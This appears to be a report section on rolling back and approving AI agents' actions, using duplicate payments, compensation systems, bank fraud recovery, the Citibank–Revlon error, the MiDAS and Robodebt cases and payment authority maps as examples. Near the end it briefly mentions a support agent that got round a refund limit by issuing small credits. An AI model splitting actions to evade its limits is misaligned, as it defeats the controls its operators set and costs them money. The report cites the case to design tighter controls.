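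In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank. An agent transferred money, then the software restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before the transfer and let it continue. The agent made the transfer twice in all ten runs with a restoration and in none of the ten without one. The checkpoint was in the worst possible place, so the result shows how duplicates arise, not how often they occur. Still, the researchers found users or developers reporting similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. Some reported that emails were sent again, and others that a tool ran twice after a person had approved it once. The second problem means an approval gate can itself cause a duplicate payment.

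Changing when the software saves its progress doesn't solve this. If the agent pays before recording the payment, a crash in between can lead to a second payment. If it records the payment first, a crash in between can leave the supplier unpaid. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that the order of the two steps can't keep the agent's records consistent with the outside world, and recommends safeguards such as idempotency.

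An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. An idempotency key is a reference that the sender attaches to a request to make it idempotent. The bank stores each key with the result of the request. If another request arrives with a stored key, the bank returns the earlier result and moves no money. The company can then retry safely after a crash, even if it doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded.

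This works only if the retry has the same key. The simulated bank checked for repeated references, but the agent made up a new one after each restoration, so the bank treated the second transfer as a new request. Zheng and colleagues explain that a language model can produce different text from the same starting point, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. Ordinary software should therefore create the key. At the payment company, the gate could use the number of the payment record that the reviewer approved, so that one approval leads to at most one payment however often the agent restarts. Banks may delete old keys, so before retrying a payment several days later, the company should ask the bank whether the first one went through.

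Approvals need similar protection. If an agent's saved state includes a single-use approval, restoring that state also brings back the approval. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine will accept it again, as happened in both of Zheng and colleagues' tests. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every repeat. The gate should therefore store that list itself, where no restoration can rewind it.

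*ACRFence* also proposes a log, kept outside the agent, of its irreversible actions. After the agent is restored, a language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request had the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent would receive the earlier result. If the recipient or amount had changed, the software would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. The researchers haven't built this yet, and they acknowledge that the model could compare requests incorrectly.

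### Systems that compensate automatically

An agent chooses many of its steps as it works, so a developer can't write a recovery plan for every possible sequence. Several research systems try to plan recovery automatically.

*SagaLLM* applies the saga to a group of agents that plan a task together. It records the data they change, their actions and the reasons for them, and the dependencies between actions. When something fails, it follows those dependencies to find the steps that need compensation. If a flight booking fails, for example, it can cancel the hotel booked for the same trip. Chang and Geng argue that language models are unreliable at finding their own errors, so separate agents check the plan.

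RAC, Perera and colleagues' system, leaves the planning to the agent. It sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. If a call fails and the fault looks temporary, RAC tries again. If that doesn't work, it uses a language model to look for another tool that could do the job. If there is none, it compensates every completed call, starting with the latest. It then gives the agent a summary so that the agent doesn't, for instance, charge a customer for a flight change that RAC has just reversed.

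To do this, RAC must identify "cancel flight" as the tool that compensates for "book flight". A developer can list such pairs, or the tool's maker can include them in the tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find them. If it finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because harmless actions such as printing text have no opposite, and an error each time would interrupt normal work. Under this rule, RAC would also skip an email to a customer during a rollback, as if the email had no effect. An approval gate needs the opposite default, like the one in the R0–R4 scheme, which treats unknown actions as irreversible.

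Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, with a plain agent, and with an agent whose instructions explained how to recover from failures. They added three tasks with failures the instructions hadn't mentioned, and ran each method three times.

| Unexpected failure | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
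| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the closest to a real rollback because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC did best, but its results list 15 compensations, when three runs should need only six. With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, all four methods failed this task in every run. Three runs are too few to show whether the stronger model was worse, but they give no reason to expect that a better model will make rollback reliable.

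The other tests are less informative about rollback. On five planning tasks whose instructions did mention the possible failures, the plain agent succeeded in all 15 runs without a recovery system. RAC used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, compared with 52,000 to 250,000 for SagaLLM. In simulated telecom support, RAC and SagaLLM both scored about 100%, but that score also counts cases in which the agent correctly stopped without finishing the task. RAC finished 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM finished 2%, but RAC used more tokens, 176,000 compared with 100,000.

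The comparison with SagaLLM needs caution because Perera and colleagues tested a version they had repaired themselves, after they couldn't get the published code to run and received no reply from its authors. Kang and colleagues also tested an adaptation of SagaLLM's compensation method, rather than the original software, when they evaluated their own system, POLAR. The adaptation raised the average task reward in seven of 18 combinations of model and domain and lowered it in the other 11.

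Automatic compensation can also do harm. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in the task with permanent breakdowns, it replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. In a simulation this only wastes computing time, but at the payment company each compensation could be a cancelled order or a demand for a refund. A rollback system therefore needs a limit on how many steps it may reverse before a person takes over. A person must also be available when a compensating step fails, because RAC then reports an error with the job only partly undone.

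RAC and SagaLLM differ in how much they reverse. RAC undoes everything in the run, on the grounds that a partial rollback is unlikely to help once retries and alternatives have failed. That makes sense for a group trip that is pointless without the third passenger. But if one agent run contained 50 unrelated supplier payments and the last one failed, recalling the other 49 would make no sense. SagaLLM could in principle use its record of dependencies to leave those payments in place, if the record is correct. A simpler method is to give each payment its own run.

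*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies rollback to cloud computing, where agents repair faults in running services. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system works in short transactions, each with a checkpoint, and a separate "undo agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken. The system then commits or reverses the changes depending on a severity score. On two sets of test problems, its success rate in fixing faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, recommends safety rules that allow agents' actions to be rolled back, and cites only STRATUS in support.

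Cloud repairs suit this method because software can quickly measure whether a service has got better or worse. But when a payment goes to a fraudster, the bank reports success, and the first sign of trouble may be a phone call from the real supplier weeks later. The payment company could copy STRATUS's undo stack, but it would still need another way to learn that a payment was wrong.

### Finding everything a mistake affected

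Few research systems for agents include rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found some rollback mechanism in 27, or about 6%. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded after bad data had entered the system, or what it cost. By comparison, 269 works dealt with retrieving stored information. The survey doesn't cover every relevant work, but it searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so it is unlikely to understate how common rollback is.

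The figure of 27 combines systems that can restore a fact in the agent's own memory, systems that can compensate for a half-finished job, and systems that can reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last kind is even rarer than the total suggests.

They also describe a problem that snapshots and sagas don't solve. Suppose the payment company discovers on Thursday that its agent entered a fraudulent account number on Monday. Restoring the old number takes seconds, but the company must then find every payment that used the wrong one, and a list of what the agent did on Monday won't include them. The agent may also have copied the wrong number into a summary in its own memory. Correcting the supplier record doesn't change that summary, so the agent could still use it for the next payment.

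Ding and colleagues therefore argue that every action should carry a link to the records that justified it. The company has to create that link when it makes the payment, because it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. The company could store the version number of the supplier record with each payment. On Thursday, staff could then search for every payment based on Monday's version and start recovering the money.

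## Reversing decisions that have reached other people

Once a decision has reached someone outside the organisation, reversing it depends on that person's cooperation, or on a rule or court that can compel it. The time this takes varies widely. A stock exchange can cancel a bad trade the same day, whereas Michigan took about nine years to agree to compensate people it had wrongly accused of benefit fraud. The best-documented cases involve mistakes by people and conventional software, but reversing an AI agent's mistake would have to go through the same banks and courts.

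### Payments to fraudsters

A company that discovers it has paid a fraudster should first ask its own bank to recall the money. The FBI also advises the company to request a letter of indemnity, which protects a bank against claims if the recall turns out to be unjustified. The company should then file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how IC3's Recovery Asset Team handles cases that meet certain criteria. The team sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. For transfers abroad, the team works through the US Treasury's financial-crimes office and foreign police.

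The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest results. The attempted theft for transfers abroad is the overall total minus the domestic total.

| Transfers in 2025 | Cases | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the US | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

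A company shouldn't assume that it would recover 58% of its own losses. Freezing money is only the first step towards returning it, and several victims may have paid into the same account, as happened in a Missouri case in March 2025. The team also pursues only some of the frauds that people report. The category closest to the payment company's problem is business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or imitated email accounts to redirect payments. Victims reported losing $3.05 billion to it in 2025. Even if all the money the team froze had come from these frauds, it would equal only 22% of that sum. The team's average case was worth about $298,000, and banks may put less effort into a $2,000 invoice.

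The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence", but its report doesn't break results down by delay, so it doesn't show how much an extra hour or day costs. Earlier FBI guidance for transfers abroad limited the process to transfers of at least $50,000 made within the previous 72 hours, which is one indication of how much delay matters.

Delay matters because the money can move to a second bank, where the FBI's team has to find it and request another freeze. In the Missouri case, the account's owner was also a fraud victim, and criminals had told him to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In account-takeover frauds, criminals can make 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once. But a late report isn't always hopeless. In August 2025, home buyers who had sent $449,000 to a fraudster told their bank, and their lawyers tried but could not get help from the receiving bank. When the team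 then contacted that bank, the full amount was still in the account.

None of this is necessary when an agent pays a genuine supplier twice. The supplier can return the second payment or deduct it from the next invoice, and has good reason to if it wants to keep the company's business. Recovery is harder when an honest recipient believes it has a right to the money.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

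In August 2020 Citibank accidentally sent $894 million of its own money to companies that had lent to the cosmetics firm Revlon, after three people had approved the transaction. *In Re* (2022), a ruling by the federal appeals court in New York (the Second Circuit), describes what happened.

Citibank handled the payments on a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, and Revlon had asked it to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. According to the manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields. The employee who set up the payment filled in only one. A second employee checked the entry and a senior manager gave final approval, but both also believed one field was enough.

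The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. It didn't show how much, or whether the sum included the principal. The second employee expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "yes".

The extra approvals added little protection because all three people had the same mistaken belief about the software. The manager repeated it in an email, writing "Principal is going to wash." If the warning had shown that about $902 million was leaving the bank, anyone expecting $7.8 million could have seen the problem without understanding the three fields. An approval gate for AI-prepared payments should therefore show reviewers the amount and destination that the payment software will use, not the agent's description of them.

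The second employee found the mistake at about 9 a.m. the next day, during a routine comparison of expected and actual payments. Staff first suspected a software fault. Citibank sent its first recall notices at about 2:25 p.m., roughly 20 hours after the money had left. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million, or 43% of the principal. Ten managers acting for another 126 lenders refused to return about $500 million.

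The lenders had a strong financial reason to refuse. Investors doubted that Revlon could repay its debts, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Returning $500 million would have left these lenders with loans worth perhaps $100 million to $150 million.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17–20 August 2020 | Citibank sues the ten managers, and the court temporarily bars them from moving the money |
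| December 2020 | The trial takes place |
| February 2021 | The judge rules that the lenders may keep the money |
| September 2022 | The appeals court overturns that decision |
| December 2022 | Citibank reaches agreement with all ten managers |

In New York, someone who receives money by mistake must normally return it, unless they have relied on it so heavily that repayment would be unjust. As an exception, a creditor may keep money received as repayment of a debt if they did nothing to mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. This exception exists so that creditors can treat a payment as final. The trial judge applied it because the lenders had received exactly what Revlon owed them.

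The Second Circuit rejected the defence because the loan wasn't due for another three years, so the lenders weren't yet entitled to the money, and because there were enough warning signs to put their managers on notice. At one firm, a fund administrator expressed surprise at a full repayment that Citibank's statement hadn't mentioned. None of the ten managers asked Citibank or Revlon about it. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the court also said keeping the money would be a "huge windfall" for the lenders, whereas returning it would leave them with the loan they had agreed to make.

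The court's freeze may have mattered as much as its final ruling. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) reported that Citibank feared it would struggle to recover the money once the managers had passed it on to their clients, even if it won its appeal. The appeal could also have taken longer. According to LSTA, a trade association for the loan market, the judges first planned to refer the question to New York's highest court but decided against it, partly because a referral usually adds at least a year.

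By mid-December 2022, about three-quarters of the mistaken payments had come back, according to a court filing by lawyers for both sides (Reuters, 2022). Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory* adds that the last holdouts agreed to return their share of the remaining $504 million. Citibank stood to recover almost all the principal, but it had spent 28 months without much of it and had paid for a trial and an appeal. The payment company couldn't go through the same process to recover a $2,000 invoice.

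For smaller sums, custom and contracts are more useful than courts. American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* quotes the loan-market association's statement that participants routinely return incorrect payments. After the 2021 ruling put that custom in doubt, hundreds of loan contracts included "Revlon blocker" clauses, designed to stop lenders from keeping mistaken payments. The payment company could require suppliers to return overpayments within a set number of days. Such a clause would help recover duplicate payments, but not payments to fraudsters, who have no contract with the company.

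### Benefit decisions in Michigan and Australia

A government that wrongly takes money from people can pay it back without anyone else's cooperation, but this still took years in two well-known cases, Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt. The cases show how hard it can be to put things right after software has made thousands of accusations. Both systems compared records and applied fixed formulas rather than using modern AI, so they are not evidence of how often a language model would make mistakes.

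Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

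The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. About 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone were wrong, as were about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the lower error rate with their involvement doesn't prove that they corrected half the errors. But their involvement didn't make the findings reliable.

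Michigan refunded about $21 million. People who had suffered further losses then had to establish that they could sue the state for damages, which the Michigan Supreme Court didn't confirm until July 2022. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. By then, some of those accused had gone through bankruptcy. A refund doesn't reverse a bankruptcy or restore the credit record of someone the state labelled a fraudster for years.

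Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, involved a simpler mistake on a larger scale. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the government often divided annual income from tax records evenly across the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without a job, averaging would assign them A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, and they would appear to have worked while claiming benefits. Before the scheme, staff usually checked such differences with employers, but now recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

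In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020, the government had already agreed to refund the money. The settlement added A$112 million, less than A$300 per eligible person. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

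The money came too late for some people. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. Many others described fear and shame about debts they couldn't explain.

Part of the delay came from treating each mistake as isolated. Members of an Australian appeals tribunal ruled in 2017 that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, and most people with similar debts never heard about the rulings. If one successful appeal shows that a rule is wrong, the organisation should find every other decision that used it and reverse them together, without waiting for people to complain.

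These cases also affect how an organisation should calculate the recovery share for decisions about people. For benefits, it should count the claimant's loss, including the effects of the delay, and not just the sum on its own books. From the government's point of view, Australia repaid everything it had unlawfully collected, but a person who went without that money for four years recovered much less than they had lost.

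### Cancelling trades

Stock exchanges have unusually clear rules for rollback. In the US, a broker can ask an exchange to cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was far from the market price. The broker generally has to ask within 30 minutes of the trade. The exchange usually decides within another 30 minutes, and at the latest before trading starts the next day.

The usual guidelines for trades during normal hours depend on the share price. For shares worth up to $25, a trade has to be at least 10% away from the reference price, which is normally the price of the last sale before it. The threshold is 5% for shares worth $25 to $50 and 3% above that. These percentages double outside normal hours. The rules apply to prices, so they offer no general remedy to a firm whose software bought the wrong company's shares at the market price.

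When an exchange cancels a trade, the firm gets back its whole trading loss on it. The deadlines are short because other people act on trades quickly. Suppose a trader buys shares at $40 because of someone else's error and sells them ten minutes later at $60. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader still has to deliver the shares and may have to buy them again at $60 or more, which moves part of the loss to someone who made no mistake.

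Any fixed cut-off also produces arbitrary results near the line. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades priced at least 60% away from earlier levels, but investors who had sold at a 59% discount kept their losses. Two US regulators noted in their joint report on the crash that uncertainty over which trades will stand can make firms less willing to trade just when the market most needs buyers. A more predictable rule can leave a firm with losses from its own mistakes, as happened to the broker Knight Capital in 2012, when exchanges cancelled its mistaken trades in only six stocks.

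US exchanges now rely more on preventing such trades. Price bands stop most shares from trading too far from recent prices during normal hours, and since 2022 exchanges have generally let trades within those bands stand. The payment company could copy this approach by blocking any invoice far above a supplier's usual range.

### Reinstating employees

A court or labour board can order an employer to take back someone it wrongly dismissed and to pay their lost wages, but the order may come months or years later. By then, the employee may have another job or may not want to work for the same managers.

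Paul Weiler's *Promises to Keep*, a 1983 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, summarised the older American evidence on workers whom employers had illegally dismissed, mostly for supporting a union. About 40% of those entitled to reinstatement went back, and almost 80% of those who did were gone within a year or two. If both figures apply to the same group, about eight in every 100 workers entitled to reinstatement returned and stayed.

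Those numbers are too old and too specific to predict what would happen after an employer mistakenly dismissed someone on an AI system's advice. Workers who return to an employer that fought their union can expect a hostile reception, while an employer that admits a mistake after two days might welcome the worker back. But reinstatement is also rare in Britain. Employment tribunals there can order it after an unfair dismissal, but they do so in fewer than 1% of the cases that employees win, and most of those employees receive money instead.

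Reinstatement usually ends up as what this report calls compensation, though it looks like restoration. An employee may receive back pay for all the lost wages and still never return to the job. An employer that uses AI to recommend dismissals can't count on giving people their jobs back, so it needs to find mistakes before it tells employees they are dismissed.

### Why deletion does not undo disclosure

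An organisation that sends data to the wrong person can ask them to delete it. It can also take down a web page, withdraw a password or ask a court to forbid further use. These measures only limit later access, and the organisation often can't check that every copy was deleted, because the recipient may have forwarded the message, taken a screenshot or kept a backup.

In August 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a public request for staffing numbers with a spreadsheet that also contained a hidden sheet listing the surnames, initials, ranks or grades and workplaces of almost 9,500 officers and staff. The file was on a website for less than three hours. Within a week, the chief constable said he believed dissident republicans, who have attacked police officers, had the information. Taking the file down hadn't removed the danger, and some officers feared for their families'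 safety.

Reversing a disclosure quickly still helps if nobody has opened the data, and some mistakes are minor because the recipient is trustworthy. A company's accountant who receives the wrong supplier's invoice will probably delete it when asked. But an approver can't know in advance that every unintended recipient will cooperate. For disclosures, the recovery share should be zero unless the organisation has evidence that nobody accessed the data, such as a log from a system it controls.

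Disclosed passwords and bank card numbers are a partial exception, because the organisation can make them useless by issuing new ones, whereas a medical diagnosis or a home address is harder to replace.

### Shared rollback arrangements

These routes are separate, and most began as responses to human mistakes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems that would let people void or undo agents' actions. These would include a mechanism that carries out the reversal and an interface through which people can perform or request it. Banks already have something similar for fraudulent transactions, as do social media companies for harmful posts. Chan and colleagues want to make such systems easier to use, prepare them for more requests and extend them to areas that have none.

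They give several possible uses. If a malicious message spread from one agent to another, the operator of the messaging system could withdraw it before more agents read it. Two companies could also agree in advance that their agents' deal would be void if an independent monitor found that one agent had manipulated the other. Such an agreement would address one of the problems in the Citibank case, because both sides would know when a transaction was final and who could reverse it.

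Chan and colleagues suggest that rollback tools would be useful even if few organisations adopted them. This is true of mistakes inside one company, where nobody else has to agree, but it is less convincing for payments and purchases, because the recipient, its bank or the seller would also have to take part. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they may not want to. Online merchants would find it harder to predict demand if agents' orders could be cancelled later, and somebody would have to pay for reviewing the requests. Governments could require participation where the benefits justify it, as US law already does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

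A more basic worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences of your mistakes. If users could easily reverse their agents' actions, they would have less reason to monitor the agents, and developers would have less reason to build good oversight tools. The cost would fall on whoever ran the rollback system. For example, if a shared scheme refunded all the payment company's mistaken payments for free, the company would have no financial reason to pay anyone to review the 58 payments that its screen holds each day, even though its suppliers would still suffer from the errors.

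Chan and colleagues suggest a remedy from insurance, in which users could pay a premium for access to rollback or bear part of each loss. If the payment company had to pay the first $500 of every mistake, for example, it would still save money by preventing one. They also ask whether access could depend on how reliable an agent is, which would give developers a reason to improve it. They present these ideas as a research agenda and don't estimate how much less carefully people would monitor their agents. The incentive to monitor is unlikely to disappear with today's payments, because rollback is neither free nor complete.

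### What a wrong $2,000 payment still costs

In the running example, the payment company recovers an average of 60% of the money from wrong payments that its gate releases, and each recovery attempt costs $100 in staff time and bank fees. Both figures are invented. The 60% happens to be close to the FBI's 58%, but it also covers duplicates and other honest mistakes, so the FBI's figure doesn't confirm it.

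For a payment of amount *L*, a recovery share *r* and an attempt that costs *c*, the remaining loss is:

*L* × (1 − *r*) + *c* = $2,000 × (1 − 0.60) + $100 = $900

The company gets $1,200 back, loses the other $800 and spends $100 on the attempt, so rollback cuts the average cost of a missed error from $2,000 to $900. If reviewers stop every wrong payment the screen holds, the two it misses each day cost $1,800 instead of $4,000. If the company reviewed payments only after making them, its ten daily errors would cost $9,000 instead of $20,000.

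At a 60% recovery share, a $100 recovery attempt is worthwhile only if the payment is larger than about $167. For a $2,000 payment, it is worthwhile if the company expects to recover more than 5%. But the company has to estimate the recovery share from the errors its gate misses. Suppose six of its ten daily errors are duplicates that suppliers refund in full and the other four are frauds that return nothing, so the average recovery is 60%. If the screen catches every duplicate but misses two of the frauds, rollback recovers nothing, and each missed fraud costs $2,100, including the attempt.

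The $900 also leaves out the losses of suppliers whose money went to someone else.

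## Deciding who may approve, hold, release and reverse

A gate that holds a payment has to send it to someone with the authority to decide. Most organisations already record such authority in three ways. A delegation schedule lists the spending limit for each post, such as $10,000 for a department head and $100,000 for a director. Separation-of-duties rules stop any one person from controlling a transaction from start to finish, as the maker-checker split does for payments. A responsibility chart shows who does each task in a process, who answers for the result, and whom they must consult or inform.

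All three assume that people do the work. An agent that isn't listed in the delegation schedule can in practice spend whatever its passwords allow. The maker is also harder to identify. If a purchasing manager tells the agent to pay an invoice and then approves the payment, the log lists an agent and a manager, but the manager has both requested and approved the payment. The company should therefore treat whoever instructed the agent as the maker. A second agent isn't an adequate checker either, because two agents that run on the same model may misread an invoice in the same way.

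### Five separate rights

An approval gate also needs finer distinctions than "may approve up to $10,000". At the payment company, five rights can belong to five people.

| Right | What the holder may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Confirm that a proposed action is correct | The warehouse manager confirms that the goods arrived |
| Hold | Keep the action from taking effect | A clerk stops a payment with an odd account number |
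| Release | Let the action run | The payments supervisor sends the payment to the bank |
| Reverse | Start a rollback | The manager on duty asks the bank to recall the money |
| Pay for a reversal | Spend money on the recovery | The finance director agrees to hire a lawyer |

Approval and release need different knowledge. For a supplier payment, a warehouse manager can confirm the delivery but doesn't know the supplier's bank details. Release and reversal are also worth assigning to different people, because someone who released a wrong payment may be slow to admit it.

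Companies can easily forget to give staff the authority to spend money on reversals. If staff need permission before they spend $100 on a recovery attempt, a fraudster who received the payment may empty the account while they wait. But if recovery were free for the department whose AI agent makes the mistakes, that department would have less reason to prevent them. The company can give the payments team a recovery budget in advance and charge each attempt to the department responsible.

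Stopping one action is also different from stopping the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an air traffic control example in which controllers and their supervisors may immediately ignore or override any recommendation in their sector, and may also disable a malfunctioning system. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues recommend that software for coding agents let users reject a single action without ruling out the whole approach, and rule out an approach without rejecting the single action. A payments clerk who finds one bad invoice only needs to be able to stop that payment, but if the agent has started paying every invoice twice, someone on duty needs to be able to stop the agent.

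### Letting many people hold but few release

A mistaken hold delays a payment, but the company can end it at any time. A mistaken release costs the company $900 on average, even after rollback. This is a reason to let almost anyone hold a payment but only a few people release it. Letting more staff hold payments also makes use of what they know. For example, a receptionist who takes a call from a puzzled supplier may be the first to learn that its bank details are wrong.

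Under US rules for offshore oil and gas, any worker may stop a job that creates an imminent danger, but only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the platform may restart it, after deciding that the danger has passed. That person must record the decision in writing.

Toyota's line-stop cord is a gentler version. When an assembly worker pulls it, a light and a sound alert the team leader, but the line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point. If the two of them solve the problem before then, the leader cancels the stop. Pulling the cord is therefore mainly a way to ask for help without much disruption. A payment hold could work similarly. If the supervisor answered before the bank's daily cut-off, a mistaken hold wouldn't delay the payment.

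There are good arguments against letting everyone hold. If the company had 200 employees and each held one payment a week, they would add 40 a day to the 58 that the screen already flags, and the same few people would have to clear them all. An employee could also use a hold to press a supplier for a favour, and a manager could use one to keep cash in the company until the end of the quarter. For some decisions, a hold isn't the safer choice. If a benefits office holds a new claimant's first payment, the claimant may go without a meal or miss the rent, even if staff can easily end the hold. Each hold should therefore have a recorded reason and, as the next section explains, an expiry date.

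The opposite problem is that staff might not use their right to stop work. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, a survey found that only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal, according to the *New York Times*. Stopping the job would have taken more courage than reporting a problem. At General Motors' factory in Fremont, California, workers learned that the line must never stop, even when they could see defects passing. After Toyota and General Motors reopened the factory as a joint venture in 1984, many of the same workers used the cord, and quality soon came close to that of Toyota's Japanese factories. The cord was only one of many changes, so it doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the same people did behave differently under different managers.

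*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that employees need both permission to intervene and confidence that colleagues and supervisors will recognise that permission when they use it. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats authority as real only if overriding the system "carries no career cost under a throughput metric". Every hold counts against a payments supervisor whose bonus depends on paying invoices within two days. The company could leave held payments out of that target.

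### An authority map for supplier payments

The payment company's map covers four sizes of payment. The roles and limits are invented, but the structure would suit many organisations.

| Payment | Who may release it after a hold | Deputy | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 | Any payments clerk | Another clerk | Goes to the payments supervisor after four working hours |
| Over $500, up to $5,000 | Payments supervisor | Senior payments clerk | Goes to the finance manager after four working hours |
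| Over $5,000, up to $50,000 | Finance manager | Financial controller | Goes to the finance director after two working hours |
| Over $50,000 | Finance manager and finance director together | Financial controller, for one of them | Stays on hold, and the software alerts the chief executive |

The company still uses the screen to choose which payments to hold, but it also holds every payment over $50,000, whatever its score. It makes only a few payments that large each month, so they barely change the daily total of 58 holds.

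The $2,000 invoice with the new bank details goes to the payments supervisor. Under the map, the supervisor phones the supplier on a number the company held before the details changed, because a fraudster may have supplied any newer number. If the supervisor is away, the senior clerk decides. Deputies need a stated period of cover and their own logins. If the supervisor shares a password instead, the deputy's decisions will be logged under the supervisor's name.

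A payment is never released just because an approver hasn't responded. In every row but the last, an unanswered request goes to someone with a higher limit. In the last row, the payment stays on hold. The waits are short for larger payments because paying a big supplier late could do it damage.

No one may decide on a payment, even within their limit, if they instructed the agent to make it, entered the supplier's bank details, chose the supplier, or have a financial or family interest in the supplier. The software can detect the first two from its logs, but staff have to declare the others. The same rules apply to deputies. If the supervisor entered the new bank details and the senior clerk is the supplier's cousin, the payment goes to the finance manager.

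The limits apply to the total the company pays a supplier in a day. Otherwise, an agent could split a $4,500 invoice into nine payments of $500 and have clerks approve them all. The support agent avoided a refund limit in a similar way, by issuing small credits.

The rules for reversing a payment depend on whether the company suspects fraud. If it does, the manager on duty may immediately ask the bank to recall a payment of any size and tell the finance director afterwards, because a delay could cost the whole amount. Taking money back from a genuine supplier is less urgent and more likely to hurt someone who did nothing wrong, so the finance manager must agree and someone must contact the supplier first. The payments team can spend $500 a day on recovery attempts. Trying to recover the two wrong payments that the screen misses each day would use $200 of that. Only the finance director can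 approve legal fees.

Adding more approvers to each row would help little if they all made the same mistake, as Citibank's three approvers did. For payments over $50,000, the finance manager might therefore check the bank account with the supplier while the director checks the contract and the amount.

### Approval boards and peer review

The choice of who should approve has been studied most in software. Many companies require a team to get approval from a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposals from many teams, before changing a live system. The alternative is peer review, in which a colleague of the change's author approves it. Both satisfy separation of duties, since someone other than the author decides.

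DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, compares organisations using surveys. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) draws on almost 1,000 respondents that year and more than 31,000 over six years. Some 38% of the 2019 respondents worked in technology and 12% in financial services. They reported how often their organisation released software, how long a change took to go live, how many changes caused failures and how quickly staff restored service. DORA sorted the organisations into four groups by these measures and looked for practices that predicted good results. In the weakest group, a typical respondent reported that 46–60% of changes caused failures, compared with 0–15% in the other three.

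Approval boards and other heavy approval processes predicted slower and less stable delivery. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA attributes this to slow approval, which leads teams to release changes in larger batches that are more likely to fail. It recommends peer review supported by automated tests, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It also found that teams performed better when they clearly understood the approval process, which is a reason to show the whole authority map to everyone who works under it.

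Surveys of this kind can't establish that boards cause the poor results. The respondents rated their own organisations, and companies with unreliable systems may be more likely to create a board. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, says in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* that some organisations introduce boards after a series of failures. It also cites an earlier analysis of the 2014–2017 surveys that found no correlation between outside approval and the rate of failed changes.

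The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing technology change* uses company records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none that year. Nearly 68,000 major changes caused 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

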